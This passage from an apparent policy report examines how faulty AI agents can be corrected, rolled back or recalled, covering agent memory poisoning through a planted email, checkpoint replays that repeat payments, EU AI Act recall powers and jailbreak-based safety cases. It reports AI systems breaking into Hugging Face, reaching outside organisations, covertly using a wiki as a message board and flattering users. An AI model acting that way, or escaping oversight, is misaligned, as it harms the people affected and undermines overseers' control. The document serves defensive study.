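
Zhu and Wang propose that each provider check the authorisation again just before an action takes effect. In a small test without real outside services, an already scheduled action went through in all three runs that lacked this check and in none of the four that had it. The operator also has to account for every message in transit between providers. If one provider can't report what it still has open, the correct result is "indeterminate", however long the operator has waited.

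The agent's memory is harder to clean up because agents use stored memories to write new material. For example, an attacker sends an email saying that invoices from a certain supplier don't need approval, and the agent saves this as a memory. Later it includes the statement in a summary of company rules, adds the summary to its retrieval index (which it uses to search stored text), and writes a skill for paying that supplier. Even if someone deletes the original memory, the agent can still find the rule in the summary and apply it through the skill.

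*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says a full rollback has to cover all of these, along with permissions, saved plans, files shared with other agents and anything the agent has sent out. It recommends isolating the suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, since deletion could destroy the evidence needed to find the copies. The operator then has to test whether the old behaviour returns. In the example, this would mean giving the agent another invoice from that supplier and seeing whether it asks for approval.

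Restoring the whole memory from a backup avoids the search but also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. If the email arrived on day 3 and someone noticed on day 30, the operator loses 27 days of memories. The operator also has to know that the email arrived on day 3, because a backup from day 10 would bring the false rule back.

Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found that most defences try to keep bad material out of an agent's memory or stop the agent from acting on it. There is little evidence on repairing what an agent has already derived from such material. One system they describe, SafeEvolve, retires skills found to be unsafe, and in its tests the agents never retrieved a retired skill again. The tests didn't cover other material the agents had derived from those skills. An operator can therefore report which copies it found and repaired, but can rarely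 be sure it found them all.

Frimpong points out that a biased risk score can stay in a client's file after the organisation withdraws the system that produced it, and that staff who later read the file may treat the score as fact. Staff may also keep using the system's categories out of habit, or lose the skill to decide without it. The evidence for these habits is thin. Amazon scrapped an experimental hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but nobody outside the company has established whether it affected how recruiters later judged applicants. The harm in the Dutch childcare benefits case is much better documented. Youth-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, and switching off the algorithm and correcting the files could not undo those removals.

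### Restoring a saved state and compensating for an action

Many harnesses save checkpoints, records of a task's progress that an operator can restore if something goes wrong. Restoring a checkpoint changes only what the agent's own software has stored, so it doesn't recover money or unsend an email. To deal with effects like these, the operator needs a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the earlier one as far as possible.

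Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo what it has done since, and can make it repeat those actions. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that pays invoices using LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. Suppose a company has $10,000 in its account and receives an invoice for $4,000. An employee approves the payment, and the software saves a checkpoint marked "approved, not yet paid". The agent pays, leaving $6,000, but its program crashes before recording the payment. The software then restores the checkpoint, which still lists the invoice as unpaid. The agent pays it again under the same approval, leaving $2,000.

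If each payment has a unique reference, a bank can guard against duplicate payments by rejecting a second request with the same reference. However, *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a language model may write a new reference when it repeats the step, and the bank then treats the request as a new payment. The harness should therefore create the reference once, before the first attempt, and store it where restoring a checkpoint can't erase it.

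Restoring the checkpoint again won't recover the extra $4,000 and could lead to a third payment. The operator should first pause the agent and compare the agent's records with the bank's. The operator can then ask the supplier to return the money or count it towards the next invoice. Finally, the operator has to correct the agent's saved state to show two payments and one expected refund. The money may still be lost if the supplier has gone bankrupt.

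A sent message is usually harder to compensate for. If an agent has emailed the wrong price to a hundred customers, the company can send a correction, but some may already have placed orders, and the company may have to honour the wrong price. If the agent has sent out confidential data, a correction achieves almost nothing, and the company can only warn the people affected and cancel any passwords the data contained.

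Restoring an old state can also undo a revocation. *ACRFence* mentions a reported problem with Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which single-use tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. Before letting a restored agent run, an operator should therefore repeat every revocation made since the backup.

Developers often don't say which of an agent's actions they could reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two and a partial account in another 38. Some of the systems may have recovery procedures that their developers haven't published, so this doesn't show how many agents lack them.

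### An experiment on governed upgrades

It is safer to catch a faulty version before it does anything that needs compensation. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on this with a simulated robot arm that had three skills, grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each skill was a separate module that the researchers could upgrade without changing the agent that chose between skills.

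For each skill, the researchers prepared six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. The faulty upgrades were incompatible with the rest of the software, required more permissions, behaved more aggressively or removed features needed for recovery. The researchers then compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades and repeated the comparison 15 times. The first never upgraded. The second, "naive" upgrading, installed every new version immediately. The third, "governed" upgrading, checked each version's compatibility, tried it in a sandbox and ran it alongside the old version without letting it control the arm. If the new version passed, the system installed and monitored it, and returned to the old version if something went wrong.

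In the final round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% under naive upgrading and zero under governed upgrading ($p = 0.003$). The spread of the results suggests that nine of the 15 naive runs had an unsafe activation in that round and six had none. The researchers made more than half of the upgrades deliberately faulty, and the naive strategy installed every upgrade, so the 60% depends heavily on their choice of upgrades and doesn't estimate how often real upgrades are unsafe.

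Governed upgrading was safer, but it may have limited the arm's performance. The arm completed 65.5% of its tasks without upgrades, 72.9% with naive upgrading and 67.4% with governed upgrading. Governed upgrading therefore kept only about a quarter of naive upgrading's improvement, although Qin and colleagues say it kept most of the benefit. The difference between the two upgrading strategies could be due to chance ($p = 0.094$).

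The researchers also tested recovery after an upgrade was already in use. They disturbed the arm with sensor noise, delayed movements and objects in unexpected places. When the system tried to return to the old version, it reached a safe, working state 79.6% of the time. They calculated from the recorded data that the rate would have been 4.2% without rollback. As a check on this method, they reran two other variants and got results within two percentage points of the calculated ones, but they didn't rerun the one without rollback.

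Removing the means of recovery naturally lowers the success rate sharply, so the calculations for the other steps are more informative. The rate fell to 58.3% when the system didn't check before installation whether an upgrade would interfere with recovery, and to 52.1% without monitoring after installation. Keeping the old version is therefore not enough, because an upgrade can prevent the system from returning to it, and a system that notices a fault late is less likely to recover.

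### How far the results apply to language-model agents

Qin and colleagues argue that developers could put a new version of a whole model through the same steps. The sequence does apply, and careful enterprise customers already use something like it. But the percentages don't, because the researchers designed their checks around the kinds of fault they planted. A language model can develop a fault that nobody thought to test for, as GPT-4o did when it began flattering its users.

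Recovery was also easier in the simulation, which can instantly return the arm to a safe position. The researchers acknowledge that this would be harder with a real arm. For an agent that sends emails and payments, a successful rollback would get the agent working again but would not reverse what it had already sent.

The researchers always knew what to restore because only the skills changed in the experiment. But a language-model agent may have rewritten its memory since the upgrade. If the operator restores only the old model, that model will start work with memories written by the faulty one.

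*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes checks for new versions of language-model agents. A new version must do clearly better at one chosen task, and not much worse at any protected ability, on test cases that weren't used to develop it. A version that passes goes to a limited group first. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but hasn't tried the method on a real agent.

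The method would need a lot of testing. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from the true value by chance. With scores between 0 and 1, showing with 95% confidence that a new version is at most $\epsilon$ worse takes about

$$n = \frac{2\ln 20}{\epsilon^2}$$

test cases, if the two versions score the same on average in the test. For a margin of 0.05, that is about 2,400 new cases for each protected ability. Lonkar's full method needs more, because it also checks the scoring and allows for repeated attempts. A developer could manage this for a planned upgrade, but an urgent fix would have to go out after a shorter test, with the agent's permissions restricted until the remaining results come in.

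## Legal powers to order corrections, withdrawal and recall

A company that could fix or withdraw an agent may not want to, or may not agree that anything is wrong. Governments can then try to force the company to act. The European Union has the most explicit legal powers to do this, but an order achieves little if the company can't reach the faulty copies.

### The recall provisions of the EU AI Act

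The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents. Each set of rules has its own recall provision.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as an agent that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a public benefit. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it without waiting for an order, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Under Article 79, a national authority can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall itself, with a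 deadline of at most 15 working days.

No provider has to comply with Article 20 yet. The 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. This gives providers some reason to prefer small patches to a thorough redesign.

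Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission can already use it. The Commission may request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so under the text the Commission could request one without evaluating the model first, though a court would presumably expect good evidence.

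Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This extension covers GPT-4o but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to begin with informal talks. The Commission calls these talks the Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says the Office may use its formal powers if the talks aren't sufficient.

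The first formal step is usually a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

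The next step is a request for measures under Article 93. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which a provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can accept the offer, make it binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

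A provider that ignores a request for measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 adds rules on written replies and access to the case file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This process probably takes months at least, and the provider could keep the model running in the meantime.

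The fine may also be too small to force a company to comply. A company's best model probably brings in far more than 3% of its turnover, so the company could ignore the request, pay the fine and still earn more than it would by complying. But most large providers would probably comply, because refusing would risk further fines and lose them the trust of customers who have to obey European law themselves.

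### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests also covered copyright.

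In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

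The next known step was another request for information. In October Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). They concerned two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

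Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Even if it does, a recall may be the wrong remedy, because an unreleased model has no copies on the market to withdraw or recall. The developer would instead have to change how it runs its tests.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a request to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. Article 93 doesn't require it to publish such requests, so it could have made one confidentially. But every formal step it had described was a request for information.

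The Commission may also use its powers sparingly. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. US President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A recall of a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

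### What an order could achieve for each architecture

An order works best against a hosted assistant, because the provider can switch off the model within hours. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A European order would be easier to apply selectively than the US directive of June 2026, which required Anthropic to know its users' nationality. A provider can block European accounts by billing address and location, although some users would get around this with a virtual private network. Users elsewhere would keep the faulty version, so if Europe had 15% of a model's accounts, blocking all of them would leave the other 85% still using it.

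For enterprise agents, a provider can cut off customers who use its servers but can only tell those with their own copies of the weights to stop. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require customers themselves to suspend a high-risk system they have reason to think is dangerous. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not help with a faulty agent on a defence ministry's classified network.

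The developer of an open-weight model can receive an order but can't fully comply with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* explains that the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a model and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. The developer could delete its official repository but not the copies people had already downloaded. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent failure, so a developer that has done everything possible has a good defence. The Commission might argue that releasing the weights was itself negligent, but it's unclear whether a court would agree.

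The Commission would then have to find the other hosts. A website that stores someone else's model, or a user who uploads a mirror, is probably not its provider, so Article 93 doesn't apply to them. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally require the modification to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few of the fine-tuned and quantised versions on Hugging Face come close.

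Authorities could try to use other laws, such as the EU's rules on illegal online content, against hosting platforms if they can show that the model itself is illegal. They could also approach the companies that rent out servers. But the ten largest hosts accounted for less than half of the Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues observed, so this would miss many copies.

Blockchain-based agents raise a more basic problem, because an order must be addressed to a person or an organisation, and a smart contract is neither. If the agent depends on a company's hosted model, the Commission can act against that company. If someone holds a pause key or the upgrade authority, a court with jurisdiction over that person could order them to use it. If a contract needs three of five signatures and each signer lives in a different country, the authorities need cooperation from at least three of those countries.

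If nobody can change a smart contract, authorities can only order people not to use it. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts because they are not property, since nobody can own or control them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. The ruling concerned one American sanctions law, but other laws that depend on an owner or operator may have the same gap.

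Lawmakers can instead require smart contracts to have a stop function before anyone publishes them. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, did this for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, though in 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the requirement. Such a rule could influence companies that want European customers, but it wouldn't prevent an anonymous developer from publishing a contract without a stop function.

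### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for flaws in the software around a model. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, such as a desktop agent or a smart speaker. It also covers the manufacturer's servers if the product needs them to work. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website.

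From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. They must normally do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off. This default could have protected many of the OpenClaw users who missed the January fix.

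Manufacturers must also provide security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Users who worry that an update will break something could then install the fix and postpone the new features.

The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Manufacturers don't have to report vulnerabilities that nobody is exploiting yet.

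Open-source software gets different treatment depending on who supplies it and why:

- A company that sells open-source software, or makes money from it in another way, has the full duties of a manufacturer.
- A foundation or company that supports an open-source project intended for commercial use, without selling it, counts as a "steward". It needs a cybersecurity policy, must cooperate with authorities and has limited reporting duties, but authorities can't fine it.
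- A volunteer who publishes code without any commercial purpose has no duties under the Act.

A company that sells a ready-made assistant built on OpenClaw would therefore be responsible for the whole product, including the parts written by volunteers. If it found a flaw in those parts, it would have to report the flaw to the maintainers and share any fix it developed. Someone who installed OpenClaw directly from the project would have less protection.

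The Act concerns cybersecurity, so a manufacturer wouldn't have to correct an agent that flatters its users. It defines software as computer code, so it's unclear whether a file of weights published separately counts as software. National authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of a product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk, but the Act doesn't require ordinary users to install updates.

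### California's shutdown bill and its successor

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million and use more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

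A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and all copies and modified versions controlled by the developer. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had limited the requirement to what the developer controlled after developers of open models complained that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. This change made the requirement possible to meet, but it would also have let a developer comply by switching off its own servers while thousands of downloaded copies, which are the hardest to recall, kept running.

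The bill would have closed a small part of this gap by requiring large computing providers to be able to shut down the models of customers who used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. Running a downloaded copy usually takes far less computing power.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires transparency but not a shutdown capability. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

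SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face without physically injuring anyone, so it isn't clear that the law would require a similar incident to be reported.

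The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they respond to such incidents. If a developer promises in its framework to maintain a way to shut a model down and then doesn't, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer decides whether to make the promise. SB 53 gives the state no power to order a correction or recall.

In October 2026, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that California should have a stronger power: the ability to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). A judge would have to hear evidence before granting such an order, whereas the June directive took effect at once. A temporary injunction could work faster than the EU's procedure for fines, but the court, like any other authority, would need someone who could carry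 out the order.

### Vehicle recalls as a comparison

American vehicle recalls can draw on a list of the affected products and their owners, which most AI recalls would lack. Every car has an identification number, and states record who owns it. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It then has to notify owners, fix the defect for free and report every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. Dealers can't deliver an affected new car until they have fixed it.

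The regulator can use these reports to approximate the residual share for each recall. This share often stays well above zero because some owners ignore the recall letter or never receive it. Manufacturers can now fix many software faults over the air, without a dealer visit. American law still calls such a fix a recall, but for an AI agent it would be a patch, since the product stays in use.

A high recall completion rate doesn't prove that the fix works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to make Autopilot check more carefully that drivers were paying attention. It sent the new software over the air, but NHTSA opened an investigation four months later because updated cars had crashed. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

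Waymo has even more control than Tesla, because it operates its whole fleet of driverless taxis. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November, before it filed the recall, so the residual share was zero by the usual measure. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. A regulator that counted only updated cars would have missed these violations.

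A company that controls every copy of its software may still have no fix to install. In November 2026 Waymo issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, according to the car news site Carscoops. Until there is a fix, such a company can reduce the risk only by restricting where and when its cars drive or by taking them off the road. The provider of a hosted agent could likewise restrict or suspend the service.

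## Correction time as a premise in a safety case

Most legal powers to order a correction apply only after a fault is discovered. Before release, a developer can explain in a safety case why its system is safe enough. If that argument relies partly on the developer fixing faults quickly, correction time is one of its premises, and the conclusion may be false if a fix comes too late.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

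A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases, and leading AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, log or other record that establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

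The example is a pilot system in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. The claim was that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The evidence was a test on 200 invented bids, in which inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0% with two humans and 2.8% with a human and the AI. The argument was that the government already accepted the human process, so it could also accept one that was no worse.

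### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a safety case for an imaginary hosted assistant that could help a beginner cause large-scale harm. A beginner here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer can't claim that the assistant is unable to help, so it argues that safeguards make the help too hard to get. Its main claims, slightly simplified, are:

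- C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold.
- C1: The only way it could do so is by helping beginners along one particular route to harm.
- C2: If the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
  - C2.1: The developer corrects the deployment within one month of identifying that the risk is too high.
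  - C2.2: The developer's tests don't underestimate the risk over the coming month.
  - C2.3: The estimated risk for the coming month is below the threshold.
- C3: The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks. It updates the assistant and the filters every 24 hours, using newly discovered jailbreaks as training data.

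### The uplift model

The developer needs a number for the risk, so Clymer and colleagues calculate the uplift, the extra harm to expect each year because the assistant is available:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

$R_{\text{post}}$ is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and $R_{\text{none}}$ is the expected harm with no assistant:

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt \qquad R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

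Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one. The function $p(t)$ gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The paper's printed equation for $R_{\text{none}}$ mistakenly uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. The equation above uses $p_{\text{none}}$, which matches the paper's definitions.

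Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. The average chance of success is 0.1% with no assistant, 0.2% with the safeguarded assistant and 0.8% with an assistant that has no safeguards. The expected harm is then $2 million, $4 million and $16 million a year, respectively. The uplift is $2 million with safeguards and $14 million without them. If the threshold is $8 million, the developer can release the assistant only if the safeguards work.

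In this model, safeguards reduce the risk by costing attackers time:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The curve $p_{\text{pre}}$ is for the assistant without safeguards, $r$ is the number of harmful requests, $Q$ is how many an attacker makes per day, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get them all past the safeguards. An attacker who makes 60 requests at two a day needs 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days for the same chance of success, and many will give up before then.

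To estimate $E(r)$, the developer hires a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. They should be more skilled than a typical beginner. To give them good reason to try hard, the developer pays them for success and excludes anyone with shares in the company. It doesn't ban their accounts during the test, but it adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time.

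The uplift also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, if a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, $p_{\text{none}}$ rises and the uplift falls, even though the world has become more dangerous. A low uplift means only that this assistant adds little to the risk.

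### Where the argument depends on patching

The daily updates affect the risk estimate. A red team member who finds a jailbreak could use it to get answers to every request on the list that same day. According to the experts in the example, a real beginner would benefit from at most three answers a day, because an attempt also involves other work. During the test, the developer therefore patches after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The estimate is realistic only if the developer patches just as reliably after release. If patching took a week, a beginner could get 21 useful answers from one jailbreak instead of three.

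Claim C2.1 covers problems that the daily updates don't solve. The red team keeps testing after release and may search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. If the results suggest that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary.

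A simulation tested whether a one-month correction time would be short enough in the worst case. In the simulation, beginners start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears that gets past the safeguards for any harmful request, and the assistant then behaves as if it had none. The risk rises gradually because attackers still have weeks or months of work to do. In the example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

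### When a correction comes too late

The argument holds only if the developer notices the jailbreak and corrects the deployment before the risk reaches the threshold:

$$d + c < \tau$$

Here $d$ is the time from the jailbreak's appearance until the developer recognises the danger, $c$ is the time from then until the correction is in force, and $\tau$ is the time the risk takes to reach the threshold. $d$ includes any time before the first sign of trouble, which the earlier definition of correction time leaves out.

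With $c$ at one month and $\tau$ at three, the developer has just under two months to notice a risk. C2.1 doesn't guarantee that it will, because the one-month limit starts only when the developer identifies the risk, so a developer that never noticed a jailbreak would never break C2.1. The continuing tests behind C2.2 therefore matter as much as the promise to act.

| Days to notice ($d$) | Days to correct ($c$) | Days until the threshold ($\tau$) | Result |
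|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 90 | In time, with 50 days to spare |
| 70 | 30 | 90 | 10 days late |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 days late |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | In time, with 19 days to spare |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 days late |

In the fourth case, the developer cuts off access instead of waiting for better safeguards, which is possible only if it controls access to every copy. In the last case, even an instant correction would come too late, because the risk crosses the threshold before anyone notices.

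The time available also depends on how close to the threshold the assistant was when the jailbreak appeared. Suppose the uplift rises in a straight line for 180 days, from $U_0$ with working safeguards to $U_1$ without them. If the threshold is $\theta$, then

$$\tau = 180 \times \frac{\theta - U_0}{U_1 - U_0}$$

With the earlier figures of $2 million, $14 million and a threshold of $8 million, $\tau$ is 90 days. If the safeguards were weaker and the uplift started at $6 million, $\tau$ would be 45 days. If the correction took 30 days, the developer would then have 15 days to notice the problem instead of 60.

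The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This seems optimistic, because an easy jailbreak that spreads on social media could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If it doubled the number of attempts, $U_1$ would rise to $30 million and $\tau$ would fall to about 39 days, which would leave about nine days to notice the jailbreak.

The risk may also stay high for a while after a correction, because an attacker who already got most of the necessary answers can continue without the assistant. A developer should therefore aim to finish the correction well before the risk reaches the threshold.

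### Evidence that developers respond in time

In the example, the only evidence for C2.1 is a promise in the developer's own policy. Records of past corrections would be better evidence. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills in which staff practise responding before release. If a developer completed 30 realistic drills, each within a month, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 10% of similar corrections would take longer. But a real emergency might be harder than a drill.

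Anthropic corrected and restored Fable 5 in less than a month, but the jailbreak was narrow and the company had prepared unusually well. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A universal jailbreak could take longer to fix. Anthropic's severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. For such jailbreaks, restricting access may be the only correction that is fast enough.

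Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and it relies partly on monitoring to detect and stop attacks. It requires that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days so it can study jailbreaks, although this has reduced customers' goodwill. If a jailbreak went unnoticed for more than 30 days, investigators might no longer have the records of its first use. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

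Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a highly destructive weapon, and received only an automated reply. An outsider had found the jailbreak, but as far as he could tell, nobody acted on his report.

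Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, Google could not promise correction within one month unless it was willing to restrict access instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They want an independent organisation to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Such figures would be much better evidence for C2.1 than a written policy.

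Some known faults persist from one model to the next. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer with this record could not credibly claim to correct known jailbreaks within a month.

Fast correction also doesn't help if the safeguards are too weak. In July, FAR.AI measured what it would cost to reliably break the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, less than 1% of the most a beginner could spend in Clymer and colleagues' example. If those models could give dangerous help, the risk might be above the threshold from the first day. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in this test. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave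 report that a universal jailbreak has made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, so passing one test doesn't show that a model's safeguards will withstand every attacker.

### Uncertain numbers and fast harms

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts must estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do, often with little data. A moderate error in these estimates can change the conclusion. If there were 60 attempts a year in the earlier example instead of 20, the uplift would be $6 million with safeguards and $42 million without them. The assistant would still pass the test for release, but after a universal jailbreak the risk would reach the threshold in 10 days instead of 90.

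A developer can guard against such errors by choosing pessimistic estimates. But if its tests raise too many false alarms, staff may stop taking them seriously, and the developer may needlessly restrict a useful assistant.

The argument also assumes that an attacker needs at least two weeks of work and many answers. Clymer and colleagues say that if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, the developer probably couldn't respond in time. They leave such cases open.

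This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent can carry out an attack itself instead of explaining it to a beginner over several weeks. An agent may also do harm by mistake, as quickly as Knight Capital's trading software did. For harms this fast, the safety case has to rely on limits already in force when the fault appears, such as a spending cap or a rule that a person must approve each payment.

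### Whether the safeguards will stay in place

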